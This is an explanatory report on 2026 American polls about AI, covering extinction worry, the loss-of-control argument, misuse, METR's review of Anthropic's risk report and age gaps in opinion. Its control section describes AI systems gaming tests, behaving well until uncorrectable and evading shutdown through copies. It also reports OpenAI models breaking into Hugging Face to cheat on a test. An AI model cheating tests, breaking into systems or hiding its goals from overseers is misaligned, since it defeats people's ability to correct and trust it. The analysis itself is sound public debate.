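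A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea, while President Trump dismissed such warnings. Some skeptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. In the Politico poll, 26% of adults took that view, and about half thought the companies' leaders believed their own warnings. But 74% of respondents to Quinnipiac University's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

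It is unclear how much these events affected the ABC poll because ABC News gives no earlier result for the extinction item. Worry was already widespread in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, which came almost a year before Coxon resigned, and in The Argument's, which came more than three months before. Answers to Quinnipiac's broader question about whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life had hardly changed since March. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this worry has risen since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives.

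### The argument that AI could escape human control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. The argument that it could cause human extinction has four premises, and a person has to accept all of them to reach the conclusion.

According to the first premise, AI will become far more capable than people at the things that give people power, such as science, planning, persuasion and running organizations. Humans dominate other animals because they are better at these things, and no known law of nature stops machines from becoming better still. A company can also run thousands of copies of an AI system day and night, which it can't do with a human scientist.

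Critics object that intelligence alone achieves little. A drug trial takes months however clever its designer, and factories and power stations take years to build. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for results and depend on people's cooperation. Those who accept the premise reply that AI could already do much through software and money, and could pay or persuade people to do the physical work. The objection is a good reason to expect slower change, which would give people more time to respond, but a less convincing reason to think that AI will never have great power.

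The second premise is that a very capable AI system may have goals its developers did not intend. A goal here means an outcome that the system reliably works toward, whether or not it feels anything. Developers reward a modern AI model for results that score well, and the training process adjusts billions of numbers inside it, so they don't write its goals directly. If they reward a model when its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good programs or to get past tests by any available means. Either would score well during training. OpenAI's models seem to have done something like the second when they broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on a test.

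The best objection is that today's models learn from human writing, have a good grasp of what people want, and usually follow instructions sensibly, so the failures may be ordinary faults that developers can train away. But a system can understand what people want without being disposed to do it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Good behavior under testing is also weak evidence if a system can recognize a test. Informed people probably disagree most on this point, because neither side can yet inspect a model and determine its goals with confidence.

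The third premise is that people may fail to notice and correct a system with the wrong goals before it does serious harm. Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach with more money and computing power, and impossible to reach once it has been switched off. A capable system with an unintended goal would therefore have a reason to avoid correction, perhaps by behaving well until people could no longer correct it.

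The obvious reply is that people can switch off computers and use other AI systems to watch for trouble. The mistakes of weaker systems should also give plenty of warning before anyone builds a dangerous one. A weak system that tried to deceive its developers would probably do it badly and get caught, which would give developers time to learn what works.

But switching off one machine doesn't help if copies are running elsewhere, or if hospitals and banks can't work without the system. Warnings help only if someone notices them and acts. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the intruder. And if Coxon is right about competition, a company may see a warning and still decide that stopping would only help its rivals. The premise therefore depends as much on how companies and governments behave as on the technology.

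The final premise is that AI systems beyond human control would use their power in a way that killed everyone. They could do this without hating people, just as humans have driven many species to extinction by clearing land for farms. AI systems might take over land and energy that people need to live, or kill people to stop them from building a rival AI or trying to regain control.

This step is the hardest to defend for the poll item. People live on every continent, many of them in remote places, and AI would depend on them for a long time to run mines, power grids and chip factories. AI systems might also have no strong reason to kill everyone, especially if leaving some people alive did little to hinder them. Defenders of the argument reply that robots could eventually do the work, and that a system powerful enough to take control could wait until then. Still, humanity could permanently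 lose control of its future and survive, so a respondent could accept the first three premises and reasonably not rate extinction as a high risk.

### Combining the four premises

The chance that all four premises are true is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄,

where each factor is the chance of that premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. If all four factors are 56%, *P* is about 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate. So someone can reach 10% while being barely more confident than not in every premise. At 32% each, *P* is about 1%, and at 80% each, about 41%.

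Moderate differences over each premise can thus produce estimates 40 times apart. But people often misuse the formula by judging each step as if the others had not happened. For example, they may picture today's chatbots when judging whether companies could correct an AI system, although the third factor already assumes a system much more capable than any person. That mistake makes the product too small. Dividing the argument into ten steps instead of four can have the same effect, because the product of ten fairly cautious guesses is close to zero.

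The formula also covers only one way in which AI could cause extinction.

### Human misuse

A person or government could use AI to kill on a huge scale, even if the AI works exactly as its user intends. The usual example is a new disease, which takes rare knowledge and laboratory skill to make. AI could supply much of the knowledge and help solve problems along the way. Governments could also use AI to build more destructive weapons, or hand decisions about nuclear forces to systems that then make a fatal mistake.

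Suppose one person in 50 million would release a deadly virus if they could. If 50,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one would do it is about 0.1%. If AI gives 50 million people the ability, the chance rises to about 63%, even though people are no more violent than before.

The calculation exaggerates the danger in some ways. Someone who knows how to make a virus may still fail to make it, sellers can refuse suspicious orders for materials, and AI companies can train their models to refuse to help. Killing everyone is also much harder than killing millions, because an outbreak that spreads fast enough to alarm people gives some of them time to isolate themselves. As with loss of control, it is easier to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe than that it could kill everyone.

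Preventing misuse requires different measures from preventing loss of control. Aligning a model more closely with the user's wishes doesn't help when the user wants to kill people, and may make the model more useful to him. A company can limit who has access to its model, but this works poorly once anyone can download a similar one.

Americans seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Among Quinnipiac University's respondents, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Those who chose misuse may worry about both, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The ABC item covers both dangers, so the ABC item's 33% may include people who think loss of control is science fiction but expect a terrorist or a government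 to use AI for mass killing.

### What is known about current models

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July 2026. Misalignment means goals or behavior that a model's developers did not intend. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20, a week after Ipsos finished its interviews. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's judgment was correct.

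METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples missing from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

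METR's review is reassuring mostly because the first of the four premises is not yet true. That reassurance will probably weaken, because AI companies are spending enormous sums to make their models more capable. The review, which covers only Anthropic, gives little support for thinking either that the company's July models could have caused extinction or that the same safeguards will be enough for much stronger models.

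*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% on several of the questions. The concern therefore extends well beyond a few companies, but most of these researchers thought extinction unlikely.

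Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part. Those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer, or those busiest building it may have had less time. They answered in October 2023, so they had not seen the models of 2026. Building AI systems also doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on society. The answers changed with the wording of the question, which suggests that many researchers, like the public, did not have a settled number in mind.

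### Why no poll can show whether the risk is real

Polls are good at measuring what people know about themselves, such as how they plan to vote or whether they use a chatbot. Respondents asked about jobs at least know whether their own employer is still hiring. But no respondent has private knowledge of how a future AI system will behave. The figure would still measure opinion even if Ipsos had surveyed two million people and nearly eliminated the margin of error.

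Averaging many guesses can give a good answer when people make different mistakes that cancel out. On extinction, most people rely on the same few news stories, films and public figures, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Better-informed people may judge somewhat better. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that adults who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to recognize its risks. But someone can know what current models can do without knowing whether people will be able to control later ones.

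History can't settle the question either. AI has never caused an extinction, but no system so far has had the abilities that the argument requires. Nobody can calculate a rate from past cases, the way insurers do with house fires. The evidence that could change a careful person's mind is mostly technical, such as a reliable way to detect hidden goals, or a capable model caught resisting correction outside a test.

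A poll can still show how much risk people are willing to accept. In Quinnipiac University's survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, and 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. People can prefer a pause without thinking extinction is likely, just as a passenger would refuse to board a plane they believed had a 5% chance of crashing.

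## The benefits Americans expect from AI

In the ABC poll, 34% of adults saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. Fewer saw a big chance of the other three possible benefits, which were US dominance in AI technology (30%), higher productivity (20%) and many new jobs (13%).

How pessimistic these results are depends partly on how one counts the middle answers. The full article reports that 38% saw little or no chance of higher productivity, so up to 62% may have seen more than a little chance. For new jobs, 52% saw little or no chance, which is a majority however one counts the middle answers.

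More people expected AI to make tasks easier than expected it to raise productivity. A tool can make a task easier without helping someone get more done. For example, someone who uses AI to write a complaint letter in five minutes instead of thirty may spend the other 25 minutes watching television. Some respondents may have thought that people would waste the time they saved or spend it checking for the AI's mistakes.

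Fewer than half of Americans think it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey published in July, 50% of men and 36% of women held this view, which works out to about 43% of adults.

### Good for oneself, bad for society

In the ABC poll, 42% of adults called AI good for society and 50% called it good for them personally. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% thought AI was good for them but not for society. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports answers to a similar pair of questions, asked in February, about AI's impact over the next 20 years. Pew also let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal. The table gives percentages.

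| Question | Good or positive | Bad or negative | Equally positive and negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, society | 42 | 57 | – | – |
| ABC, self | 50 | 49 | – | – |
| Pew, society | 16 | 40 | 31 | 13 |
| Pew, self | 23 | 31 | 27 | 19 |

Pew's respondents were more negative than positive even about AI's effect on themselves. In both polls, though, the net score (positive minus negative answers) was 16 points lower for society than for self. The scores were −15 for society and +1 for self in the ABC poll, and −24 and −8 in Pew's.

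One explanation is that people judge AI's effect on themselves by experience and its effect on society by the news. Experience with chatbots is mostly good. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity, 5% thought they hurt it, and 14% saw no effect. Since 49% of adults used chatbots, about six in ten users felt more productive. Slightly fewer adults (28%) said chatbots kept them better informed.

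The news Americans hear about AI is less positive. In early October, Navigator Research found that 71% of active news consumers were hearing negative stories about AI, compared with 60% of passive ones. Hearing these stories doesn't mean people believed them. The speed of a recent shift in opinion is better evidence that news influences it. Between September and October, the share of Americans with a favorable view of AI rose from 42% to 46%, and the unfavorable share fell from 51% to 45%. People's own experience of AI can't have changed much in a month, so if the shift was more than sampling error, news is a likelier cause. Tech leaders' warnings had filled the news in September, and President Trump met with AI executives at the end of that month.

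People may also believe they are luckier or more sensible than everyone else, as many drivers do. Someone who uses a chatbot carefully might expect other people to be fooled by it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a similar gap appears when neither question is about the respondent. In an October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 35% called it that risky for the average American. More people also expected AI to improve the average person's life (45%) than to make it worse (35%).

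The Wisconsin figures make more sense if people think of society as the things everyone shares, such as elections, news and the job market. AI could damage these while making each person's errands easier. A YouGov survey, *Artificial Intelligence poll results*, asked about AI's effect on many separate parts of life, and its results support this reading. The table shows some of them as percentages, combining "very" and "somewhat" answers.

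| Part of life | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ease and convenience of daily life | 41 | 24 |
| Transportation | 29 | 22 |
| Customer service | 32 | 38 |
| Schooling and education | 29 | 43 |
| American society in general | 24 | 44 |
| News and the media | 17 | 49 |
| Democracy in the US | 10 | 41 |
| Job security | 12 | 58 |

Americans are most positive about AI's effect on daily convenience and negative about its effect on the institutions they share. Losing a job is a very personal harm, but most workers think AI will take other people's jobs rather than their own, so for them job loss, like damage to institutions, is a harm to society.

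Of the three explanations, the one that seems to fit the evidence best is that individuals get the benefits of AI while society shares the harms. News coverage may determine which shared harms people think of. The gap doesn't appear in every poll. When Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 about people's own day-to-day lives, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good. Some of them may have counted higher electric bills or fake videos as part of daily life.

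### Using AI and thinking little of it

In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who used AI chatbots rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly in between. About half of the 2026 users, or 24% of all adults, used chatbots daily, and 4% of adults said they used them almost constantly. The most common purpose was searching for information (42% of adults), and 38% of employed people used chatbots for work. Fewer used them for medical advice (20%) or emotional support (10%).

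Quinnipiac's polls show that AI use rose while opinion of it worsened. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so the pessimists probably gained more from undecided people than from former optimists. Gallup reports a similar pattern between 2024 and 2026, when the share of Americans who felt somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% and more Americans came to think it does more harm than good.

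Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called it a striking contradiction that people use AI so much but trust it so little. Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew put it more mildly in The Next Web (2026), saying that Americans have "a complex relationship with AI."

People can use AI without expecting much from it. Most chatbots have a free version, so even a small benefit can make one worth using. Someone can ask for dinner ideas without trusting the answer, because a bad suggestion does little harm. People also use AI without choosing to. In Pew's survey, 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the share who use chatbots. Some workers and students use AI because an employer or teacher expects it.

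People can be right to use a tool that leaves everyone worse off. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which AI saves each user $100 worth of time a year, but each user adds 15 cents to every resident's yearly costs through higher electricity prices and more fake reviews and spam. If everyone uses AI, each resident gains $100 but bears $150 in costs, a net loss of $50. Yet anyone who stopped using it would give up $100 to save 15 cents. Each resident therefore has good reason to keep using AI, and could still truthfully tell a pollster that it is bad for the town.

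The numbers are invented, but many Americans do worry about harms like these. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, and 72% of those opponents, or nearly half of all adults, gave electricity costs as a reason. In Navigator's survey, 72% were concerned about AI flooding the internet with fake content. None of these polls can show whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

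Navigator also found that many people who dislike AI still use it. Overall, 56% of Americans used AI at least weekly, up seven points since December. Among those with an unfavorable view of AI, 35% used it. If that figure also refers to weekly use, about 16% of all adults dislike AI but use it weekly, and roughly 73% of adults without an unfavorable view use it weekly. Use and approval therefore go together, but it's unclear whether liking AI leads people to use it more or using it more leads them to like it.

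Knowing more about AI seems to make people both more excited and more worried. Quinnipiac broke down the results of its March poll by how much people felt they knew about AI. The table shows the percentage of each group who were very or somewhat excited about AI, who were very concerned about it, and who thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

| Knowledge of AI | Excited | Very concerned | Trust its information |
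|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 44 | 50 | 25 |
| A good amount | 44 | 39 | 26 |
| Just some | 37 | 35 | 19 |
| Hardly anything | 12 | 31 | 12 |

Only about 200 people said they knew a great deal, so the top row is uncertain by roughly nine points. The 19-point difference in strong concern between the top and bottom rows is still too large to be due to chance. If unfamiliarity caused most of the fear, concern should be highest in the bottom row, but it is lowest there, so AI companies can't count on wider use to win people over.

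In February, 30% of adults told Pew that chatbots already helped them be more productive, but in October only 20% saw a big chance of AI making people more productive. The 30% includes people whom chatbots helped "a little", which is weak grounds for predicting a large change for everyone. People may also have noticed that doing their own tasks faster had not obviously made anything better for anyone else.

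### Why a faster task may not help the public

Programming is a good place to look for such benefits, because AI is very good at it and programmers' work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, which is a real gain, and the share that the company later had to undo did not rise, so that measure shows no drop in quality. However, customers cannot yet use a change that is only proposed, and developers ordered to double their output may split their work into smaller changes.

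MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, so users seem to have had limited interest in the additional software.

Simple arithmetic can explain a drop from 180% to 30%. Programmers also have to decide what to build, review each other's code, test it and fix what breaks. Suppose writing code makes up a share *s* of the work behind a release, AI makes that part *k* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

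1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

A 180% increase corresponds to a *k* of 2.8. If writing code was 36% of the work, releases would rise by 30%, which matches the actual increase. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. The calculation generously treats all additional coding as useful, and 180% was the top of the researchers' range. But it shows how a programmer can correctly report a large gain in coding while customers notice little change.

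In medicine, by contrast, AI can help a few people a great deal without anyone else noticing. In the full results of the Swedish breast cancer trial, published in *The Lancet* (Gommers et al., 2026), radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. AI did not increase false alarms. Of every 100 women with breast cancer, screening with AI found the cancer in about seven more.

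Few of the women would have known whether AI had helped them. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so well over 99% of them would have had the same result without it. Those whose cancer AI helped find could not tell whether a radiologist alone would have missed it. Finding more cancers also does not necessarily save more lives, since some grow too slowly to do harm. The cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings tend to be more dangerous, so their number is a better sign of whether screening saves lives. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

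AI also saved the radiologists time, cutting the work of reading the images by 44% in interim results, according to ecancer (2026). Patients benefit from that only if clinics use the time to see more women or see them sooner. A clinic could instead employ fewer radiologists and keep the savings, or pass them on to taxpayers, who would be unlikely to credit AI for a slightly smaller health budget.

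Many Americans seem to expect companies to keep the savings from AI. Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports that 35% expected AI to have a mostly positive effect on business efficiency and 17% a mostly negative one. For the cost of living, 15% expected a mostly positive effect and 33% a mostly negative one. Someone who expects AI to make companies more efficient but raise the cost of living has little reason to call it a benefit. Respondents may have doubted that competition would pass the savings on to customers, or expected AI's demand for electricity to raise their bills.

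### What optimists expect

Optimists can object that the ABC poll left out the benefits people care about most, since none of its four items mentions science or medicine. In Navigator's survey, 67% found medical advances appealing, almost as many as for finding information, which ranked first. In September, CBS News also found Americans optimistic about scientific advances, although they were more pessimistic than optimistic overall.

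These hopes are for benefits that reach people who don't use AI, the reverse of what happened in the town with the electricity bills. A new drug helps patients who have never opened a chatbot, and once researchers know how to make it, anyone can use the knowledge. If AI speeds up research, the public could gain far more than AI's users do, and judging AI by its help with emails would miss most of its value. Optimists can add that harms such as lost jobs come early and are easy to see, while a treatment that AI helped discover may take ten years to reach a hospital, and no one there will credit AI for it.

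They also answer the programming studies by arguing that companies can remove bottlenecks, since AI can learn to review and test code as well as write it. In the formula above, if AI made 90% of the work 2.8 times as fast, rather than 36% of it, releases would rise by 137% rather than 30%. On this view, the 30% reflects how far companies had adapted by 2026 and is a poor guide to how much AI can eventually do. The argument has merit, but it is weaker where the slow step is a clinical trial that must follow patients for years, or where people don't want more of the product. Users' modest interest in the additional software suggests that weak demand may limit the gains from faster programming.

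A more basic difficulty is that people can find a benefit appealing without expecting it. Nearly everyone likes the idea of better medicine, including people who think AI won't provide it or that a company will charge too much for it. In CBS News's May poll, 71% thought AI companies were trying to advance science and medicine, and 68% thought they were trying to make everyday tasks easier. That 68% is twice the share who told ABC there was a big chance of AI making such tasks easier, so many people may believe the companies are trying but doubt they will succeed.

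Americans are nonetheless more optimistic about AI in health care than in other areas. Quinnipiac's respondents split almost evenly on health care, with 45% expecting AI to do more harm than good and 43% expecting more good than harm. In education, 64% expected more harm and 27% expected more good.

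## Why younger adults are more uneasy

In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those 40 and older. If everyone had answered as those 40 and older did, the national figure would have been 53% instead of 57%.

The published results include much less on age differences over specific harms. The only reported gap is over losing the ability to make decisions, which adults under 50 were more likely to rate a high risk. On hacking and job losses, ABC News reports only that majorities in every age group saw a high risk, so the age gap there could be large or nonexistent. It gives no age figures for inequality or extinction. Younger adults judge AI more harshly overall, but the published results don't show which harms they have in mind.

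### Whether the gap could be chance

As with the gaps between the parties, the margin of error for a gap between age groups combines the margins of both. If shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of groups with *n*₁ and *n*₂ people give an answer, it is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

Suppose a pollster interviews 400 people under 30 and 1,600 people aged 40 and over, and 65% of the younger group and 53% of the older group call AI bad for society. The margin of error on the 12-point gap is 5.3 points, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain it. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the smaller group, so interviewing another 1,000 older people would barely reduce the margin of error, while interviewing another 400 younger people would reduce it a lot.

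The actual margin of error is similar. The poll's crosstabs list a margin of 5 points for adults under 30 but none for adults aged 40 and over. If the older group makes up about five-eighths of adults, its margin is about 2.5 points. The margin for the difference between the two groups is then 5.6 points, or 7.9 if only half the sample answered the question. The gap is larger than both figures. News articles tend to mention the biggest of many gaps, so chance results appear in print more often than the 95% confidence level suggests, but a chance gap this large would still be rare.

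The gaps between adjacent age groups are less certain. The 6-point gap between people under 30 and those in their thirties has a margin of error of about 7 points, calculated the same way. The 6-point gap between people in their thirties and those over 40 barely exceeds its margin, and only if everyone answered the question. The poll is good evidence that the youngest adults are more negative than those over 40, but it can't show at what age opinion changes.

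### Harsher judgment without more worry

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Pew's February survey. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on society and on them personally. In June, Pew instead asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found the most concern among people 65 and older, though the youngest adults were close behind. The table gives percentages for each age group from both surveys.

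| Answer | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society will be negative (February) | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Not sure about its impact on society (February) | 8 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| AI's impact on them personally will be negative (February) | 37 | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| More concerned than excited (June) | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |
| Ever use chatbots (February) | 66 | 61 | 42 | 23 |
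| Use chatbots daily (February) | 31 | 34 | 19 | 7 |
| Chatbots hurt their creativity (February) | 20 | 14 | 7 | 2 |

Part of the February gap arose because many older people had no opinion. Among those who expected a positive or negative impact, 77% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest expected a negative one, which cuts the gap from 13 points to 7. This can't explain the gap in the ABC poll, where almost everyone chose good or bad.

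Older people can be concerned about AI without having a firm view of what it will do. A retired person who rarely uses a chatbot may find AI unsettling but tell Pew that she isn't sure how it will turn out, while a student who feels fairly comfortable using AI every day may firmly expect it to turn out badly.

Quinnipiac University's results from March also show little difference in worry by age. In Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008), 35% were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of millennials (born 1981 to 1996) and 39% of baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964). And 55% of Generation Z expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, the same share as among all adults. Pew likewise found no real age difference on whether AI is advancing too quickly. Between 61% and 65% of every age group agreed that it is.

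Young Americans are more likely than older Americans to think AI will be bad for society, though it is too simple to say they are more afraid of it. Their view of its effect on society has also changed quickly. In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share was 39% in 2026, about the same as the 40% in 2023. Young adults went from 10 points below the national figure in 2023 to 8 points above it in 2026.

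### Disagreement over jobs

Polls differ on whether young adults are more pessimistic than others about AI and jobs. The table shows the percentage of each group expecting fewer jobs or job opportunities.

| Poll, 2026 | Youngest group | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | 81 | 70 |
| Pew Research Center, June | 73 | 71 |
| Gallup | 75 | 79 |
| CBS News, May | 57 | 65 |

Sampling error can't explain why the top and bottom rows disagree. In the CBS News poll, people under 30 were 10 points less pessimistic than everyone else. The margin of error for that difference is about 7 points, based on the weighted size of each group and CBS's published formula, which allows for unequal weights. If Generation Z made up a fifth of Quinnipiac's sample, its members were about 14 points more pessimistic than everyone else, with a margin of about 8.

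The question wording may explain some of this. CBS asked about the number of jobs, while Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities," which may be more likely to make people think of looking for a first job.

The way pollsters find respondents may matter more. YouGov drew respondents for the CBS survey from its panel of volunteers, and young people who sign up to take online surveys may be keener on technology than their peers. Quinnipiac dialed random telephone numbers, and Pew mails invitations to random addresses. But few of the people Pew invites end up answering, and *Methodology* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts its cumulative response rate at 3%.

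Other answers in the CBS poll suggest that its young respondents were unusual. Thirteen percent of those under 30 thought government policy would "certainly" make sure that AI is used appropriately, compared with 3% to 5% of the older groups. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the distrust of government and business that other pollsters have found among young adults.

YouGov also conducted the other survey that suggests younger adults are more optimistic, a February poll for *The Economist*. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 22% of people aged 18 to 29 expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, compared with 17% of all adults. A negative effect was expected by 42% of the younger group, almost twice the share who expected a positive one, and by 45% of all adults. The differences between the younger group and all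 adults are small enough that they could easily be due to chance in a group of a few hundred people.

Pew and Gallup probably give the best picture. In their surveys, young adults expect job losses about as often as everyone else, which is new. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose by 12 points, compared with 8 points among people aged 30 to 49 and 5 or fewer among older groups. In Gallup's surveys, the share of young adults expecting fewer jobs rose by 13 points in a single year, and the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

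### An effect of age, generation or year

If the gap is an age effect, young adults dislike AI because they have careers to start and many years of AI ahead of them. They should then mellow as they get older, and the next group of young people should be just as negative. A generation effect would come from something that people born around 2000 went through together, such as chatbots arriving while they were studying, and it would still shape their views at 40. A year effect would come from events in 2025 and 2026 that changed young adults' opinions more than older adults'.

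One poll can't tell these effects apart, because in 2026 the people under 30 and the members of Generation Z are the same people. Repeated polls help less than one might hope. Suppose a statistician predicts a person's unease as

*a* × age + *b* × birth year + *c* × survey year.

The survey year is a respondent's birth year plus their age, give or take a birthday. Adding 1 to the yearly effects of both age and birth year and subtracting 1 from the yearly effect of the survey date therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Many combinations of the three effects fit any steady trend equally well, however many people the pollster interviews.

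Sudden changes are more informative, and Pew's surveys contain two. The table shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65+ | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

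Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, a clear year effect. From 2024 to 2026, concern rose by another 16 points among people under 30 and by 4 among those aged 30 to 49. It fell by 9 points among people aged 50 to 64 and did not change among the oldest group. The 2021 figures are less comparable because the question then described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do (Pew Research Center, 2026, topline).

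In these figures, younger adults were the least concerned age group in 2022 and remained so until 2025. This suggests that their current unease about AI isn't simply a result of being young.

A simple generation effect does not explain the rise either. The group aged 18 to 29 spans twelve years, so only about a sixth of its members turned 30 and were replaced by new adults in the 22 months between the 2024 and 2026 surveys. For this turnover alone to raise concern by 16 points, the newcomers would have had to be 96 points more concerned than the people they replaced, with nearly all the newcomers worried and almost none of those who left. Most of the rise must therefore have come from people already in the group who changed their minds.

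The remaining explanation is that something about 2025 and 2026 affected young adults more than others. The effect could last, because people can keep an opinion they formed at 22 for the rest of their lives. Pew could find out by surveying the same people again after they turn 30 and comparing them with people who are then in their twenties. If today's young adults were still unusually negative in 2036 and the younger group was not, a lasting generation effect would be the best explanation. If the younger group was as negative as today's young adults are now, and today's had become less so, the best explanation would be age. If both groups were more relaxed and the age gap had closed, the unease was probably a reaction to the events of these years.

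### Weak hiring

The decline in entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI fits the timing well. It became clear from 2024 onward, and it has mostly affected people in their early twenties. A 22-year-old who expects AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years is making a prediction about most of her career, so she has more reason to call AI bad than a 60-year-old with the same expectation, who will have retired by then.

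An August poll by Axios and the research firm Generation Lab covered 1,075 people aged 18 to 34. According to Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 78% thought it would be somewhat or very difficult to find a job, and 27% believed that an employer had replaced them or someone they know with AI. A small number of lost jobs could produce that 27%. If AI had replaced one person in 160 at random, and everyone heard about job losses among 50 acquaintances, about 27% would know someone who had been replaced. Respondents may also be wrong about the cause, as Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) mentions remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners as other possible reasons for weak hiring. But people who wrongly blame AI for a failed job search will dislike it as much as those who are right.

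Quinnipiac's results fit this explanation less well. Among employed adults, 26% of Generation Z were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, compared with 34% of millennials, though the question left out people still looking for work. Fear for one's career also doesn't explain why Generation Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets by a wider margin (69% to 24%) than all adults did (51% to 36%).

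### Heavier use and disrupted schooling

Young adults may be more negative than older people because they use chatbots more and have seen more of their faults, but this can't explain why they are more negative than people in their thirties and forties. In Pew's February survey, people aged 30 to 49 were about as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots, and slightly more likely to use them daily, but 39% of them expected a negative impact on society, compared with 48% of those under 30. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z used AI at work less than millennials did (21% compared with 37%).

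Commentators have also used familiarity with AI to explain opposite results, so it doesn't explain much. CBS News (2026) found that young people were less worried about jobs and suggested that this might be because they knew AI better. After Quinnipiac's poll found young people more worried, the business professor Tamilla Triantoro remarked that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions."

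Young people's unease may depend more on what they use AI for than on how often they use it. Among chatbot users in Pew's survey, about 30% of those under 30 thought chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49 and 9% of those 65 and older. One in five adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49. Someone who turns to a chatbot when lonely may end up with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society than someone who uses it to tidy a spreadsheet, even if both find it helpful.

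Schooling may also help explain the difference. ChatGPT appeared when today's 22-year-olds were about 18, so they studied while teachers were still working out which uses to allow. Even students who never used it had to compete with classmates who did, and they may wonder what their degree is now worth.

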